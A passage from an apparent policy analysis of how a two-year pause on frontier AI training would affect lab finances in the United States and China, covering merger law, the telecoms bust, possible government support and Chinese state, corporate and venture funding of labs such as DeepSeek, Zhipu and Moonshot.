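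American law forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition. Regulators measure concentration with an index, which is the sum of the squares of each company's market share. A merger raises it by twice the product of the two companies' shares. The merger guidelines that American regulators issued in 2023 presume harm when a deal adds more than 100 points and takes the index above 1,800. Ramzanali cites 2025 shares of model revenue of 40 per cent for Anthropic, 27 for OpenAI and 21 for Google, which alone give an index of 2,770. Buying OpenAI would add 1,134 points if the buyer were Google and 2,160 if it were Anthropic. A buyer with 1 per cent of the market would add only 54 points, which is below the threshold.

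The shares have changed since, but a merger between two of the leaders would still fail this test by a wide margin. The companies could argue that OpenAI would otherwise collapse. Courts accept that defence only if the failing company could not reorganise in bankruptcy and had no other buyer that would harm competition less. Amazon or SpaceXAI might well be such a buyer. Competition law would therefore probably steer a failing lab towards a rich company with a weak model business.

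### The telecoms bust

American telecoms companies went through a similar loss of funding after 2000. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the boom from 1997, when new technology and regulation made demand very hard to forecast. Companies laid fibre-optic cable for internet traffic that had not yet arrived. The equipment makers Lucent, Nortel and Cisco financed more than $10 billion of their customers' purchases, so they lost money when the customers failed.

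The Dallas Fed measured the fall in share prices, Newswise published estimates of the lost investment and jobs, and ISE Magazine's *The Perils of Irrational Exuberance* gives the amount of unused fibre.

| Measure | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment makers' shares, March 2000 to September 2001 | Down 86%, a loss of $793 billion | Dallas Fed |
| Long-distance companies' shares, roughly the same period | Down 65%, a loss of $113 billion | Dallas Fed |
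| Investment that companies might never recover | Up to $700 billion of $900 billion | Newswise |
| Jobs lost in one year | Almost a third of a million | Newswise |
| Fibre lying unused in 2001 | About 95% of 80 to 90 million miles | ISE Magazine |

Dozens of leading companies went bankrupt. One of the largest, Global Crossing, had built a fibre network linking 27 countries. Its shares were worth about $48 billion at their peak, according to Lightwave's *Global Crossing accepts USD500m bid from Hutchison and ST Telemedia* (2002). The Los Angeles Times' *Global Crossing Purchase Effort Dies* reports that it filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with $12.4 billion of debts. The auction drew only three credible bids, and the winners paid a third of what they had first offered, according to CBS News' *Global Crossing Settles For Less*.

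The final deal gave a Singaporean company 61.5 per cent of Global Crossing for $250 million, which values the whole company at about $407 million. InternetNews' *FCC Approves Global Crossing Deal* cites the company's claim that its network cost more than $15 billion to build, while Lightwave puts the cost at $7 billion. The valuation was therefore about 3 to 6 cents per dollar of construction cost, excluding any debt that stayed with the company. That ratio might alarm lenders to a half-empty data centre.

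The sale also took a long time. The Hong Kong company Hutchison was originally a joint buyer, but American officials worried about its alleged ties to the Chinese government, according to Light Reading's *Finances are moving along, but a hoped-for buyout may be delayed*. Hutchison withdrew in April 2003 after failing to satisfy them (Hutchison Telecommunications, 2003). The remaining buyer belonged to an arm of the Singaporean government, and regulators cleared it only in October 2003 (Los Angeles Times, *Global May Be Solvent by Next Week*, 2003), more than 20 months after the bankruptcy filing. If a lab's sale took as long, a two-year halt would be almost over, and the lab's best researchers would probably have left.

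America kept the fibre regardless of who owned it, but lost most of the companies that made the equipment. Lucent merged with France's Alcatel in 2006, and Nortel, a Canadian company, sold assets to Sweden's Ericsson after going bankrupt. In 2020, American Affairs' *Who Lost Lucent?* examined why the United States had no rival to China's Huawei.

People disagree about the cause. ITIF's *How China’s Mercantilist Policies Have Undermined Global Innovation* (2020) argues that Chinese state support for Huawei and its rival ZTE contributed to the demise of Lucent and Nortel. A former Lucent official told Marketplace (2019) that American deregulation caused both the boom and the bust. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, blames American companies' focus on short-term profit as well as Chinese subsidies and export financing. NDU Press (2020), the publishing arm of the American military's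 National Defense University, points out that Washington chose to let market forces decide.

The order of events suggests that the bust did much of the damage. Equipment makers' shares had fallen 86 per cent by September 2001, while Marketplace dates Huawei's breakthrough abroad to around 2007, when the first iPhone came out. State support probably mattered most after the bust, because Huawei could keep investing while its rivals were shrinking. This is the best historical support for the asymmetry argument. The large difference is that a binding pause would also stop Chinese labs from training better models, while Huawei was free to develop better equipment.

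### Chips and fibre

Fibre bought cheaply in 2002 could carry traffic for decades, and newcomers built businesses on it. But AI chips lose most of their economic value within a few years. Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University, cited in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down*, argues that a glut of three-year-old chips would not help newcomers challenge the technology giants, which can afford the latest ones.

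A pause makes this worse in one respect, because a buyer who kept a failed lab's cluster idle until the restart would be left with mostly obsolete equipment. In Gan's model, computing power grows sixteenfold over two years, so chips that supplied all of a lab's capacity at the start would supply about 6 per cent of what it needed to keep up at the end.

But old chips would keep more of their value for inference. Most of the fibre was unused in 2001, while demand for AI computing has usually exceeded supply. With no larger models to serve, chips that can run today's models would remain useful until they wore out or cost too much to power compared with newer ones. The buildings and power connections last much longer, so they are AI's closest equivalent to the cheap fibre. A country that kept them could install new chips when training resumed, even if every chip from before the halt had been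 scrapped.

### What Washington could do

The simplest way for the government to help would be to buy more from the labs. Defence and intelligence agencies could use existing models throughout a halt, so the income would not depend on new ones. But the lab modelled on OpenAI was about $60 billion short over two years at its planned level of spending. If government work were as profitable as Anthropic's business was in early 2026, filling that gap would take about $35 billion of extra sales a year, or roughly 70 per cent of OpenAI's current revenue.

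The government could also invest. In June President Trump said it might take stakes in companies like OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, making them "a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). In July Altman raised the idea of leading AI companies each giving the government 5 per cent of their shares (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) confirms that OpenAI had discussed such a gift. Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake at that point (PYMNTS, 2026, *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*).

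A gift of shares brings the lab no cash. If the government bought 5 per cent of OpenAI at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, the lab would receive $62.5 billion, enough to cover the two-year gap. At the price McCluskey's model implies after a halt, the same stake would bring in about $19 billion. Still, a government that already owned part of a lab would have more reason to keep it in business. Some conservatives dislike the idea of government ownership. Kyrylenko (2026), in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, objects that it would concentrate even more power in Washington.

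Loan guarantees would mainly help whoever owns the data centres. They lower the borrower's interest rate and cost taxpayers nothing unless the borrower defaults, but in a halt many borrowers could default at once. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief said she hoped for federal guarantees on data centres and chips. The company backed away from the remark and the White House rejected the idea, although an earlier executive order had encouraged agencies to support data centres with loans and guarantees.

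Washington has already given quieter help. *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* (Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, 2026) uses a law professor's distinction between overt bailouts, such as cash and guarantees, and covert ones, such as looser rules or tax relief. It counts two recent measures as covert bailouts. In August the securities regulator exempted some data-centre debt from important rules on packaging loans for sale, and in November the Senate passed a bill that would speed up permits for energy projects. "Bailout" is too strong a word for measures that also help healthy companies. They make it easier to borrow and build, but a lab during a halt would need help paying for capacity it already had.

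Overt support would be politically difficult. A new Democratic majority takes its seats in Congress in January, and Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment*, urge the party not to bail out the industry. The president has an incentive to help it. Basu (2026), in *Trump, Big AI go all-in together*, argues that neither Trump nor the AI companies could plausibly deny responsibility if their shared bet went wrong.

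Negotiators could instead write compensation into the pause. For example, the government could pay for computing capacity that labs had to leave idle, if they kept their research teams and let inspectors in. Anthropic's computing bill over two years is about $188 billion, so covering half would cost $94 billion for one lab that could probably survive without the money. Limiting payments to labs in trouble would be cheaper but would reward the ones that had planned worst. The labs probably couldn't force the government to pay. American courts seldom order compensation when a rule restricts how owners use their property but leaves it with substantial value, and the idle chips could still serve customers.

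### The Vanderbilt proposals

Ramzanali argues in a paper for Vanderbilt's policy accelerator that Congress should not bail out AI companies, related technology companies or their financiers after a crash. In 2008 the government provided trillions of dollars in loans, guarantees and purchases of securities, and the largest banks are now bigger than before. The government intervened again when Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, although the bank was not on the official list of institutions whose failure would threaten the financial system. If Congress does help AI companies, Ramzanali wants the public to get something of matching value in return, such as shares.

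This argument is weaker for a pause than for a crash. A bailout after a crash protects investors who misjudged demand, which encourages others to take the same risk. In a pause, the government would have caused the loss. But investors can hardly call a pause unforeseeable now that the heads of the labs have asked for a slowdown.

The paper proposes that, instead of bailouts, public bodies buy failed data centres cheaply and turn them into a public cloud. The national laboratories could run it through an existing programme that gives researchers access to computing power. Ramzanali warns government bidders not to push up the price, and mentions a proposal for companies to lease their spare capacity to public systems. In a halt, leasing would be quicker than waiting for bankruptcies, and it would pay the owners of idle chips and give safety researchers computing power.

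Other proposals would make more lasting changes to the industry. Congress would require disclosure of all data-centre financing, ban circular investment if it had helped cause the crash, fund AI research for public purposes and set up a digital regulator. It would also expand unemployment insurance and, if many office workers lost their jobs, hire them to do digital work for governments.

The boldest idea is a "Glass-Steagall for AI", named after the 1933 law that separated ordinary banks from investment banks. It would bar companies that develop AI models from owning data centres or designing chips. Alphabet would have to sell its cloud business, and Amazon would split in two. This would remove some of the ways one company's losses spread to another. But it would also stop cloud companies from buying a failing lab, which would rule out some of the richest buyers just when a halt made them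 useful.

### Whether fewer labs would mean a weaker country

Fewer labs would try fewer ideas. Suppose each of four labs has a 30 per cent chance of finding the next important training method. If their chances are independent, there is a 76 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, compared with 51 per cent for two labs with the same odds. The actual loss from merging would be smaller, because labs already copy each other and a merged lab could pursue several ideas at once. The merged lab would also have more chips for a single training run when the halt ended.

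Competition gives labs a reason to spend on training, and a buyer with another profitable business might not restart training quickly. Shareholders who welcomed the prospect of lower spending, as some hyperscalers' investors apparently did on 14 September, could press the new owner to keep the lab's chips on inference after the halt ended.

A merger that kept a research team together under Google or Amazon would probably harm the United States less than a long bankruptcy that scattered the team. The telecoms bust supports this, since the cables survived their owners' failure far better than the equipment industry did. The government would therefore do better to act in the first months, while researchers still had a reason to stay, than to wait until the chips came up for auction.

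## Who pays for AI in China?

Chinese AI gets its money from government funds, the profits of large technology companies, and investors who buy shares in the labs. The state matters most for chips and young companies, while companies and private investors pay for most of the work on frontier models. The asymmetry argument depends on state money sustaining Chinese labs through a pause, but that money can only help labs that the state pays for.

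### Government funds

Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* reports that China's guidance funds had 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) of committed capital by the end of 2024. Committed capital is money that a fund's backers have promised and usually pay in stages, as the fund finds companies to invest in, so the funds had less than that to spend. The total also includes about 1.3 trillion yuan in funds for public-private infrastructure projects. Without those, it is 6.44 trillion yuan, against a target of 10.39 trillion.

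Even the smaller figure may count some money more than once. A national fund often puts money into regional funds, which pass it on to smaller, privately managed funds. If 10 billion yuan went through all three levels, it could appear in the registered capital of each. Nearly a quarter of guidance-fund capital went to AI-related firms between 2000 and 2023, but that category is much wider than the labs that train large models.

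The national funds closest to AI are far smaller.

| Fund | Size | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| "Big Fund" for the chip industry (2014, renewed in 2019 and 2024) | 687 billion yuan over three phases | Chip factories, memory chips, chipmaking equipment and materials |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund (January 2025) | 60 billion yuan | Young AI companies, from computing and data to robots and self-driving vehicles |
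| National venture capital guidance fund (2025) | 100 billion yuan | Chips, quantum technology, medicines, AI and other priority industries |

The Big Fund's latest phase alone is worth 344 billion yuan, more than twice the other two funds combined. The fund has built up companies such as the chip manufacturer SMIC and the memory maker YMTC. A halt to training would not by itself stop these companies from making chips, so this part of Chinese AI could keep growing during a pause. The venture fund is meant to draw in a trillion yuan of regional and private money over its lifetime. If those investors lost interest in AI during a pause, the fund would have only its own 100 billion yuan to invest across AI and other industries.

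### Why the state took over venture funding

In 2024, state-owned investors supplied 82 per cent of new money for Chinese venture funds, which buy stakes in young companies. Foreign firms were much more important ten years ago. American and other foreign investors had backed Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu as start-ups. In 2018, deals with at least one foreign investor still made up 54.8 per cent of Chinese venture investment by value, but by 2023 that share had fallen to about 20 per cent.

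Wang attributes the fall to tension between the United States and China. In August 2023 President Biden ordered restrictions on American investment in Chinese AI and chips, and many international firms split off their Chinese businesses or left before the rules took effect. Funds that raise money in dollars accounted for nearly 14 per cent of Chinese venture fundraising in 2021 and barely 1 per cent by early 2025.

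Chinese private investors could not replace them. In 2018 new rules on asset management restricted the savings products that had been the largest source of private money for venture funds. In 2021 regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for anticompetitive behaviour, then acted against other internet companies. The ride-hailing company DiDi had to leave the New York Stock Exchange soon after joining it. Chinese companies also risked being removed from American exchanges under an American law because of a dispute over audits. A venture fund makes most of its money when a company it has invested in goes public or is sold, so investors had less reason to put money into new funds once New York was effectively closed to Chinese companies.

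The 82 per cent figure therefore partly reflects how many other investors had left. If the state put 40 billion yuan into venture funds and everyone else cut their contribution from 60 billion to 9 billion, the state's share would rise from 40 to 82 per cent with no extra public money. Venture fundraising in 2024 was in fact at its lowest level in almost a decade.

Data on AI deals show the same retreat. *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (Tng and George, 2026), an analysis for the data company PitchBook, puts Chinese AI venture investment at $23.3 billion in 2021, $7.8 billion in 2023 and $10.5 billion in 2025. Deals involving foreign investors made up 9 to 10 per cent of the total at their peak and have since fallen to 3.7 per cent. The shares are much lower than Wang's figures because the two measures count different things, but both fell by roughly three-fifths.

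Government-linked investors took part in more than 140 Chinese AI deals in 2025, up from fewer than 10 a year before 2018. That is only about one in seven of the year's 1,013 deals, which seems hard to reconcile with the 82 per cent figure. The two figures probably describe different stages of investment. The state puts money into a venture fund, and a private manager then invests it in a start-up. PitchBook would probably record the manager as a venture capital firm, even if most of the money came from a city government. So the state funds more of the sector than its recorded deals suggest, but it often leaves the choice of company to private managers.

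### Technology companies

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent build data centres and train their own models, and earn their money from advertising, shopping, games and cloud computing. Alibaba said in February 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, or about 127 billion a year. Tencent's capital spending in 2024 was 76.8 billion yuan. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that ByteDance planned to spend 160 billion yuan in 2026.

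Together that is roughly 364 billion yuan a year, or $54 billion. Not all of it is for AI, but some of these figures are nearly two years old and current spending is probably higher. Even if the total had doubled, it would be less than a seventh of the $800 billion or more that five big American technology companies are spending this year. Some of the gap exists because American export controls prevent Chinese companies from freely buying the best chips.

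Tencent can easily pay for AI from its profits, which were more than twice its capital spending in 2024. Alibaba has needed some outside money, and raised $3.2 billion from convertible bonds in September 2025, mostly for data centres. Still, like Google and Meta, both companies could keep paying their AI teams through a pause.

Alibaba and Tencent also pay for other companies' research. Tencent has put 20 billion yuan into DeepSeek this year, equal to about a quarter of Tencent's capital spending in 2024. Both own shares in Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models.

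### Zhipu and MiniMax

Zhipu and MiniMax, which listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, depend heavily on being able to sell more shares. Both spend more than twice their revenue on research.

| January to June 2026 | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 954 million yuan (about $140 million) | $117 million |
| Growth from a year earlier | 400% | 283% |
| Research spending | About 2.1 billion yuan (about $310 million) | $297 million |
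| Gross margin (revenue left after the direct cost of sales) | 26.4% | 17.9% |

Zhipu's gross margin was 50 per cent a year earlier, so its sales have grown much faster than its gross profit. MiniMax's margin improved, but the company still made an adjusted net loss of $293 million in six months, two and a half times its revenue.

Before its listing, Zhipu had raised about 8.3 billion yuan from private investors. 吕 adds up what it has raised since:

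| Month | Amount raised | What Zhipu had used by mid-September |
|---|---|---|
| January (listing) | HK$4.9 billion | All of it |
| July | HK$31.4 billion | HK$11.0 billion, in 50 days |
| September | HK$39.3 billion | None yet |
| Total | HK$75.5 billion (about $9.7 billion) | HK$15.9 billion |

If Zhipu kept spending at the pace of those 50 days, about HK$6.6 billion a month, its remaining HK$59.7 billion would last only nine months. But that spending was many times what Zhipu spent on research in the first half of the year, so much of it probably went on computing capacity. If Zhipu stopped adding capacity during a pause and spent only at its earlier research rate, the money would last more than ten years. How long it actually lasted would depend on how much computing Zhipu had already promised to buy.

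MiniMax raised about HK$16 billion ($2 billion) from shares and convertible bonds in July. If its adjusted loss is a fair guide to the cash it uses, that money would last three and a half years. Zhipu and MiniMax could therefore both get through a two-year halt without state help if they stopped expanding. They would have trouble raising more, though, because their share prices depend on growth even more than those of American labs. In June Zhipu was worth $95 billion, more than 300 times its annualized first-half revenue. OpenAI's latest target valuation of $1.25 trillion is about 25 times its revenue.

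### DeepSeek

For its first three years, DeepSeek relied entirely on the personal wealth of its founder, the hedge fund billionaire Liang Wenfeng, according to *DeepSeek Closes Record $7 Billion-Plus Funding with Unusual Deal Structure* (Yang, Liu and Osawa, 2026). PitchBook's data include a $700 million DeepSeek deal in August 2025, which is hard to reconcile with that account. When Liang began looking for investors this spring, many expected the state to take the lead. Fortune's *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (2026) reported in May that the Big Fund was the lead investor.

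When DeepSeek's funding round closed in June, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, was the largest backer, with around 20 billion yuan of his own money (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*). The round raised about 51 billion yuan, or more than $7 billion, and valued the company at around 400 billion yuan. The National AI Industry Investment Fund put in 0.98 billion yuan, less than 2 per cent of the total. The figures for both rounds come from 郑 (2026), *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, except for the state-owned companies' share of the second, which is the sum of the stakes listed in 智东西 (2026), *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek*.

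| Investor | First round (June) | Second round (October) |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 billion yuan | Almost nothing |
| Tencent | 10 billion | 10 billion |
| CATL (battery maker) | 5 billion | 10 billion |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 0.98 billion | None listed |
| State-owned telecoms and financial companies, and funds linked to them | None reported | 26 billion |
| Other companies and investment firms | 15 billion | 59 billion |
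| Total | 51 billion | 105.5 billion |

DeepSeek's first funding round had unusual terms. Most investors had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, which gave them a share of DeepSeek's value but no votes. They also had to agree not to sell for five years. The national AI fund was the only exception. It invested directly, kept its voting rights and can sell when it likes, according to EMSNow's *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round, Raises Over CNY 50 Billion*.

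At that valuation, the fund's money would have bought about a quarter of one per cent of the company. The fund could not outvote Liang, though a government has other ways to influence a Chinese company. In a pause, the lock-up would matter more than the votes. The private investors can't sell until 2031, so they would still hold their shares at the end of a two-year pause that began next year. The state fund is the only outside investor from the first round that could sell before then. This is the opposite of what the asymmetry argument implies, although the fund's stake is too small for a sale to do much damage.

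Within weeks of closing the first round, DeepSeek was negotiating a second. It wanted at least 10 billion yuan more, at a valuation of at least 480 billion yuan before the new money. In July, days before the expected signing, it told some of the investors that it was suspending the deal. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reported that Liang was frustrated by online posts about remarks he had supposedly made to investors on China's reliance on Nvidia chips and its persistent lag behind the United States. DeepSeek was probably not short of cash if it was willing to suspend the deal over these posts.

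The talks resumed, and by September DeepSeek wanted to raise 50 billion yuan. It then doubled the target, partly because advanced chips had become more expensive and it wanted to add computing capacity. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026) reported in October that the round was complete. The round valued DeepSeek at 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion), and Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* calls it the largest venture financing ever for a Chinese AI company.

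The state was much more involved in this round. China Mobile and the investment bank Citic Securities each supplied 7.7 per cent of the money, a fund linked to the insurer China Life supplied 4.8 per cent, and China Telecom supplied 2.9 per cent. Together with two smaller investors connected to the investment bank CICC, they supplied about a quarter of the round. Some of the investment firms in the table probably manage state money, so the state's share could be higher. Over both rounds, identifiable state investors supplied about 27 billion of DeepSeek's 156.5 billion yuan, or 17 per cent.

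These state-owned companies also have commercial interests in DeepSeek. Citic Securities is preparing DeepSeek's planned listing in Shanghai, which will earn it fees, and the telecoms companies sell computing power that DeepSeek needs. The state paid much more in the second round than it had in June, but none of the investors in that round has voting rights.

DeepSeek would start a pause with plenty of cash but not much of a business to support it. Liang told investors in May that the company was interested only in work that makes models more intelligent, and a halt would ban much of that work. Liang might also be less able to fund the company personally than before. The Hurun rich list put Liang's fortune at 280 billion yuan in October, but much of it is probably the DeepSeek stake, which would lose value in a halt.

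### Moonshot

The state has a larger visible role at Moonshot, but a private investor, the venture arm of the food delivery company Meituan, still led its fundraising this spring. Cheng (2026), in *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups*, reported that a Beijing city AI fund, a fund under Shanghai's state-owned Guosheng Group, and China Mobile had bought shares. By May, Moonshot had raised more than $3.9 billion in 2026.

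In July, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model came close to the best American models, and investors offered the company more than it had asked for. Moonshot raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $35 billion, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), whose headline gives the valuation in Singapore dollars. The company was already looking for another round at a $50 billion valuation.

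*Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that by September Moonshot was considering listing in both cities, partly because it needed cash. It has since filed confidentially in Hong Kong, according to Osawa's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*. Before filing, it had to undo a corporate structure built around an overseas holding company. Its hurry to list suggests that it does not expect the state to cover its costs.

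State investors can also help in ways that these sums don't include. Cheng quotes a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences who expects China Mobile to give Moonshot steadier access to computing power and a route to hundreds of millions of customers. In a pause, such help might be worth more to a lab than another share purchase. If a state-owned company let a lab use its data centres for less than they cost to run, the lab could cut its bills without raising any money.

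### How large each source is

For a rough comparison, we assume that the Big Fund's latest phase and the two national funds from 2025 spend all their money evenly over five years. The four independent labs in the table are DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax.

| Source | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| National funds for chips, AI and new technology | About 100 billion yuan |
| Capital spending by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent | About 364 billion yuan |
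| Money raised by the four independent labs in 2026 | About 285 billion yuan |

Identifiable state investors account for at least 27 billion yuan of the last row. With the national funds, that brings the state's share to about a sixth of the total. Counting local guidance funds would raise it further. If a quarter of the 6.44 trillion yuan went to AI over ten years, it would add about 160 billion yuan a year and bring the state's share to just under a third. The 160 billion figure is probably too high, because backers have not paid in all of the money and some of it may already be counted in the first row.

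These shares leave out state bank loans and cheap electricity, which would increase the state's share, and spending by other private companies, which would reduce it. They also mix chip factories with AI labs. For the four labs alone, the known state share is about a tenth, plus whatever state investors paid for their stakes in Moonshot. "State-directed" is therefore a fair description of where Beijing wants capital to go, but not of who pays for the leading models.

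The four labs raised 285 billion yuan this year, or about $42 billion, less than half of what Anthropic raised from its stock market listing in November. DeepSeek's two rounds together would cover Anthropic's current computing bill for about four months. Chinese labs spend much less, so they can last a long time on sums that would barely help an American lab. The state could also replace their private money fairly cheaply, since 285 billion yuan is less than the latest phase of the Big Fund.

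## Would Chinese state money last through a pause?

China's central government could afford to fund its AI industry through a two-year pause, and its record in chips suggests that it would keep funding much of it. But Beijing has supported industries more consistently than the companies in them. Many of the officials and fund managers who invest its money also need results within three to five years. A frontier lab with nothing to train could therefore lose its public funding even if total state spending on AI rose.

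### Why the money might last

The Hungarian economist János Kornai found that state-owned companies in socialist economies stayed open no matter how much they lost, because the state covered their losses. He called this a soft budget constraint. Gérard Roland, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Janos Kornai and the soft budget constraint* (2021), explains that companies expecting a rescue kept demanding more supplies and barely reacted to prices, which led to shortages across the economy.

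Even a government that has promised no more rescues finds them hard to refuse. *Soft Budget Constraint Theories*, a survey of the economics, treats this as a commitment problem. Suppose a state bank puts 100 million yuan into a factory, which turns out to need another 50 million to open and will then repay only 60 million. The project loses 90 million overall, but the first 100 million is already spent, so the bank does better by spending 50 million to get 60 million back than by closing the site. The managers can foresee this, so they have little reason to control costs.

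A pause could give Beijing a similar calculation about a lab. If it cost 5 billion yuan to keep a research team together for two years and 8 billion to rebuild it afterwards, a government that wanted the team at the restart would pay the 5 billion because it was the cheaper option. *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003) points out that economists apply the idea to market economies too. Washington's rescue of the banks in 2008 fits it well.

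The Big Fund for chips is the clearest sign that Beijing will keep paying for a technology it considers strategic. The government first renewed the fund in 2019, with a second phase. In 2022, investigators accused senior managers of steering billions to favoured companies and embezzling state money, but in 2024 the government launched a third phase about two-thirds larger than the second.

But the fund's history doesn't show that Beijing will keep paying regardless of results. *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era*, a study for the research institute RAND (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026), cites a reported return of 125 per cent on the first phase between 2014 and 2019, so the first renewal went to a fund that had apparently made money. And the chip company Wuhan Hongxin collapsed despite large public investments.

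Beijing's reasons for buying chips would mostly survive a pause. American export controls would probably still be in force, and China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for "extraordinary measures" on core technologies, including chips. The state also has companies that can place the orders. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that state telecoms carriers own a third of the country's data-centre capacity. The power grid companies plan to invest more than 5 trillion yuan over the plan's five years.

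Labs have a weaker claim on this support. DiPippo and colleagues write that state-owned companies dominate heavy, security-sensitive industries, while Beijing leaves fast-moving fields such as AI to private firms and steers them from outside. A state telecoms company that lost money on idle chips could reasonably expect help, but private labs such as Zhipu or Moonshot could not count on it.

### How twenty years become three

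National guidance funds are supposed to supply "patient capital", money that can wait years for a return. On paper, they can wait 15 to 20 years. But Wang found that their managers rarely invest directly, so the money usually passes through regional funds and private managers before it reaches a company.

Each step adds someone who wants results sooner. Local officials change post every three to five years, so they favour investments that will look good by their next review. An official who backed a lab in 2027 might be working in another city by 2030, when the lab had its first new model to show. Officials also often require a company to spend some of the money locally, perhaps by opening an office or a factory. A lab that needs all its cash for researchers and chips would struggle to meet that requirement.

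DiPippo and colleagues found the same problem in the local funds. These typically last six or seven years, about half as long as many hard technology companies need. They also have to invest within their own area, which often means backing weak local firms instead of the best ones in the country.

Private managers have to return money to their own backers, which has become harder as fewer companies manage to list on a stock exchange. By the time public money reaches a company, the company's investors often want it back within three to five years. A two-year pause would use up 10 to 13 per cent of the national fund's horizon, but 40 to 67 per cent of these investors' horizon.

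Investors protect themselves with redemption clauses. If a company misses a target, most often a deadline for listing, it has to buy back the investor's shares with interest. Wang reports that more than 80 per cent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals contain such a clause, and that the founder is personally liable about two-thirds of the time. According to DiPippo and colleagues, more than half of local guidance funds also had terms of this kind, which made their investments close to loans.

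Chen and Gao (2025) write in *Venture Capital 2025* that over 90 per cent of redemption cases involve both the company and the founder. That is higher than the share of contracts that bind founders, probably because investors are more willing to sue when they can also collect from the founder. Courts can seize a founder's assets, restrict their travel and add them to a national credit blacklist. China has no general personal bankruptcy law that would clear the debt.

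These clauses did little harm while the market was rising. One founder quoted in Slashdot's *Chinese Venture Capitalists Force Failed Founders On To Debtor Blacklist* recalled that investors had promised never to enforce them and kept that promise in 2017 and 2018. Investors invoked the clauses far more often as the economy weakened and listings became harder, according to Caixin's *Why China’s Venture Capital Buyback Safety Net Is Fraying* (2026). A halt would probably lead investors to invoke them more often against AI companies too.

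### A start-up that misses its deadline

Suppose two investors each put 150 million yuan into an AI start-up at the start of 2025. The company promises to list by the end of 2027 or buy back their shares with 8 per cent simple interest. A two-year pause begins in January 2027. The company can't train the model meant to attract buyers for its shares, and it misses the deadline.

Each investor can now demand 186 million yuan. If no investor does so, the company could last until early 2030, a year after the halt ends, because it has 250 million yuan left and spends 10 million a month more than it earns.

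| What the investors do | First investor | Second investor | The company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | Keeps its shares | Keeps its shares | Has cash until early 2030 |
| Only the first demands its money | Gets 186 million yuan | Keeps shares in a company with 64 million yuan | Runs out of cash by July 2028 |
| Both demand their money | Gets 125 million | Gets 125 million | Has no cash left |

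Both investors might do best by waiting if the company eventually listed at a good price. But if only one waited, it could lose nearly everything, like a depositor who waits during a bank run. A deadline also makes waiting harder. Chen and Gao explain that when a contract sets no time limit, an investor loses its redemption right if it doesn't use it within six months. Here the six months would end in June 2028, half a year before the end of the halt. The investors could agree to extend the deadline, but only if each trusted the other.

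The money would be harder to collect than the table suggests. Courts generally uphold clauses that bind founders, but they are more cautious about making the company pay, according to ECGI's *Redemption Rights in Chinese VC Deals*. The company may first have to reduce its registered capital, which requires the founder's cooperation. Investors therefore have a reason to pursue the founder, who is unlikely to have 186 million yuan. Industry insiders cited in Caixin's *China’s PE Investors Left Empty-Handed as Cash-Strapped Startups Flout Compensation Deals* (2024) estimated that fewer than one in five companies can pay after losing such a case. The clause could easily ruin the founder and break up the team without returning most of the money. If the investors' money came from a city's guidance fund, the city would lose money too.

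The founder's one good argument would be that the halt was an unforeseeable change of circumstances, which allows a court to adjust a contract under Chinese law. Few people in early 2025 expected a halt to training, but this would be harder to argue for contracts signed since September 2026, when the heads of the leading labs asked for a slowdown. Beijing could also tell funds to hold off until the halt was over. Under its January 2025 guidelines, regulators are already supposed to tolerate normal losses and not judge a fund on a single year or project.

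The leading labs are less exposed than this start-up. Redemption rights normally end once a company lists, as Zhipu and MiniMax have done, and DeepSeek's first private investors agreed not to sell for five years. Moonshot has not listed, but it raised money for years through an overseas holding company. The lawyer Zhen Liu said in *Head of China Practice, Zhen Liu, Interviewed by Mergermarket* (Gunderson Dettmer, 2025) that founders had no personal liability in 99 per cent of Liu's own offshore deals. Redemption clauses would therefore mostly hurt smaller companies, many of which build products on other companies' models.

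### Tighter city budgets

Chinese cities used to raise much of their money by selling land to property developers. In 2020 Beijing limited how much developers could borrow. Land sales collapsed, and the cities had less to put into subsidies and guidance funds. DiPippo and colleagues show that several kinds of state support have fallen since their peaks.

| Type of support | Peak | Latest figure |
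|---|---|---|
| Cash subsidies to listed companies outside finance | 240 billion yuan (2022) | 182 billion yuan (2025) |
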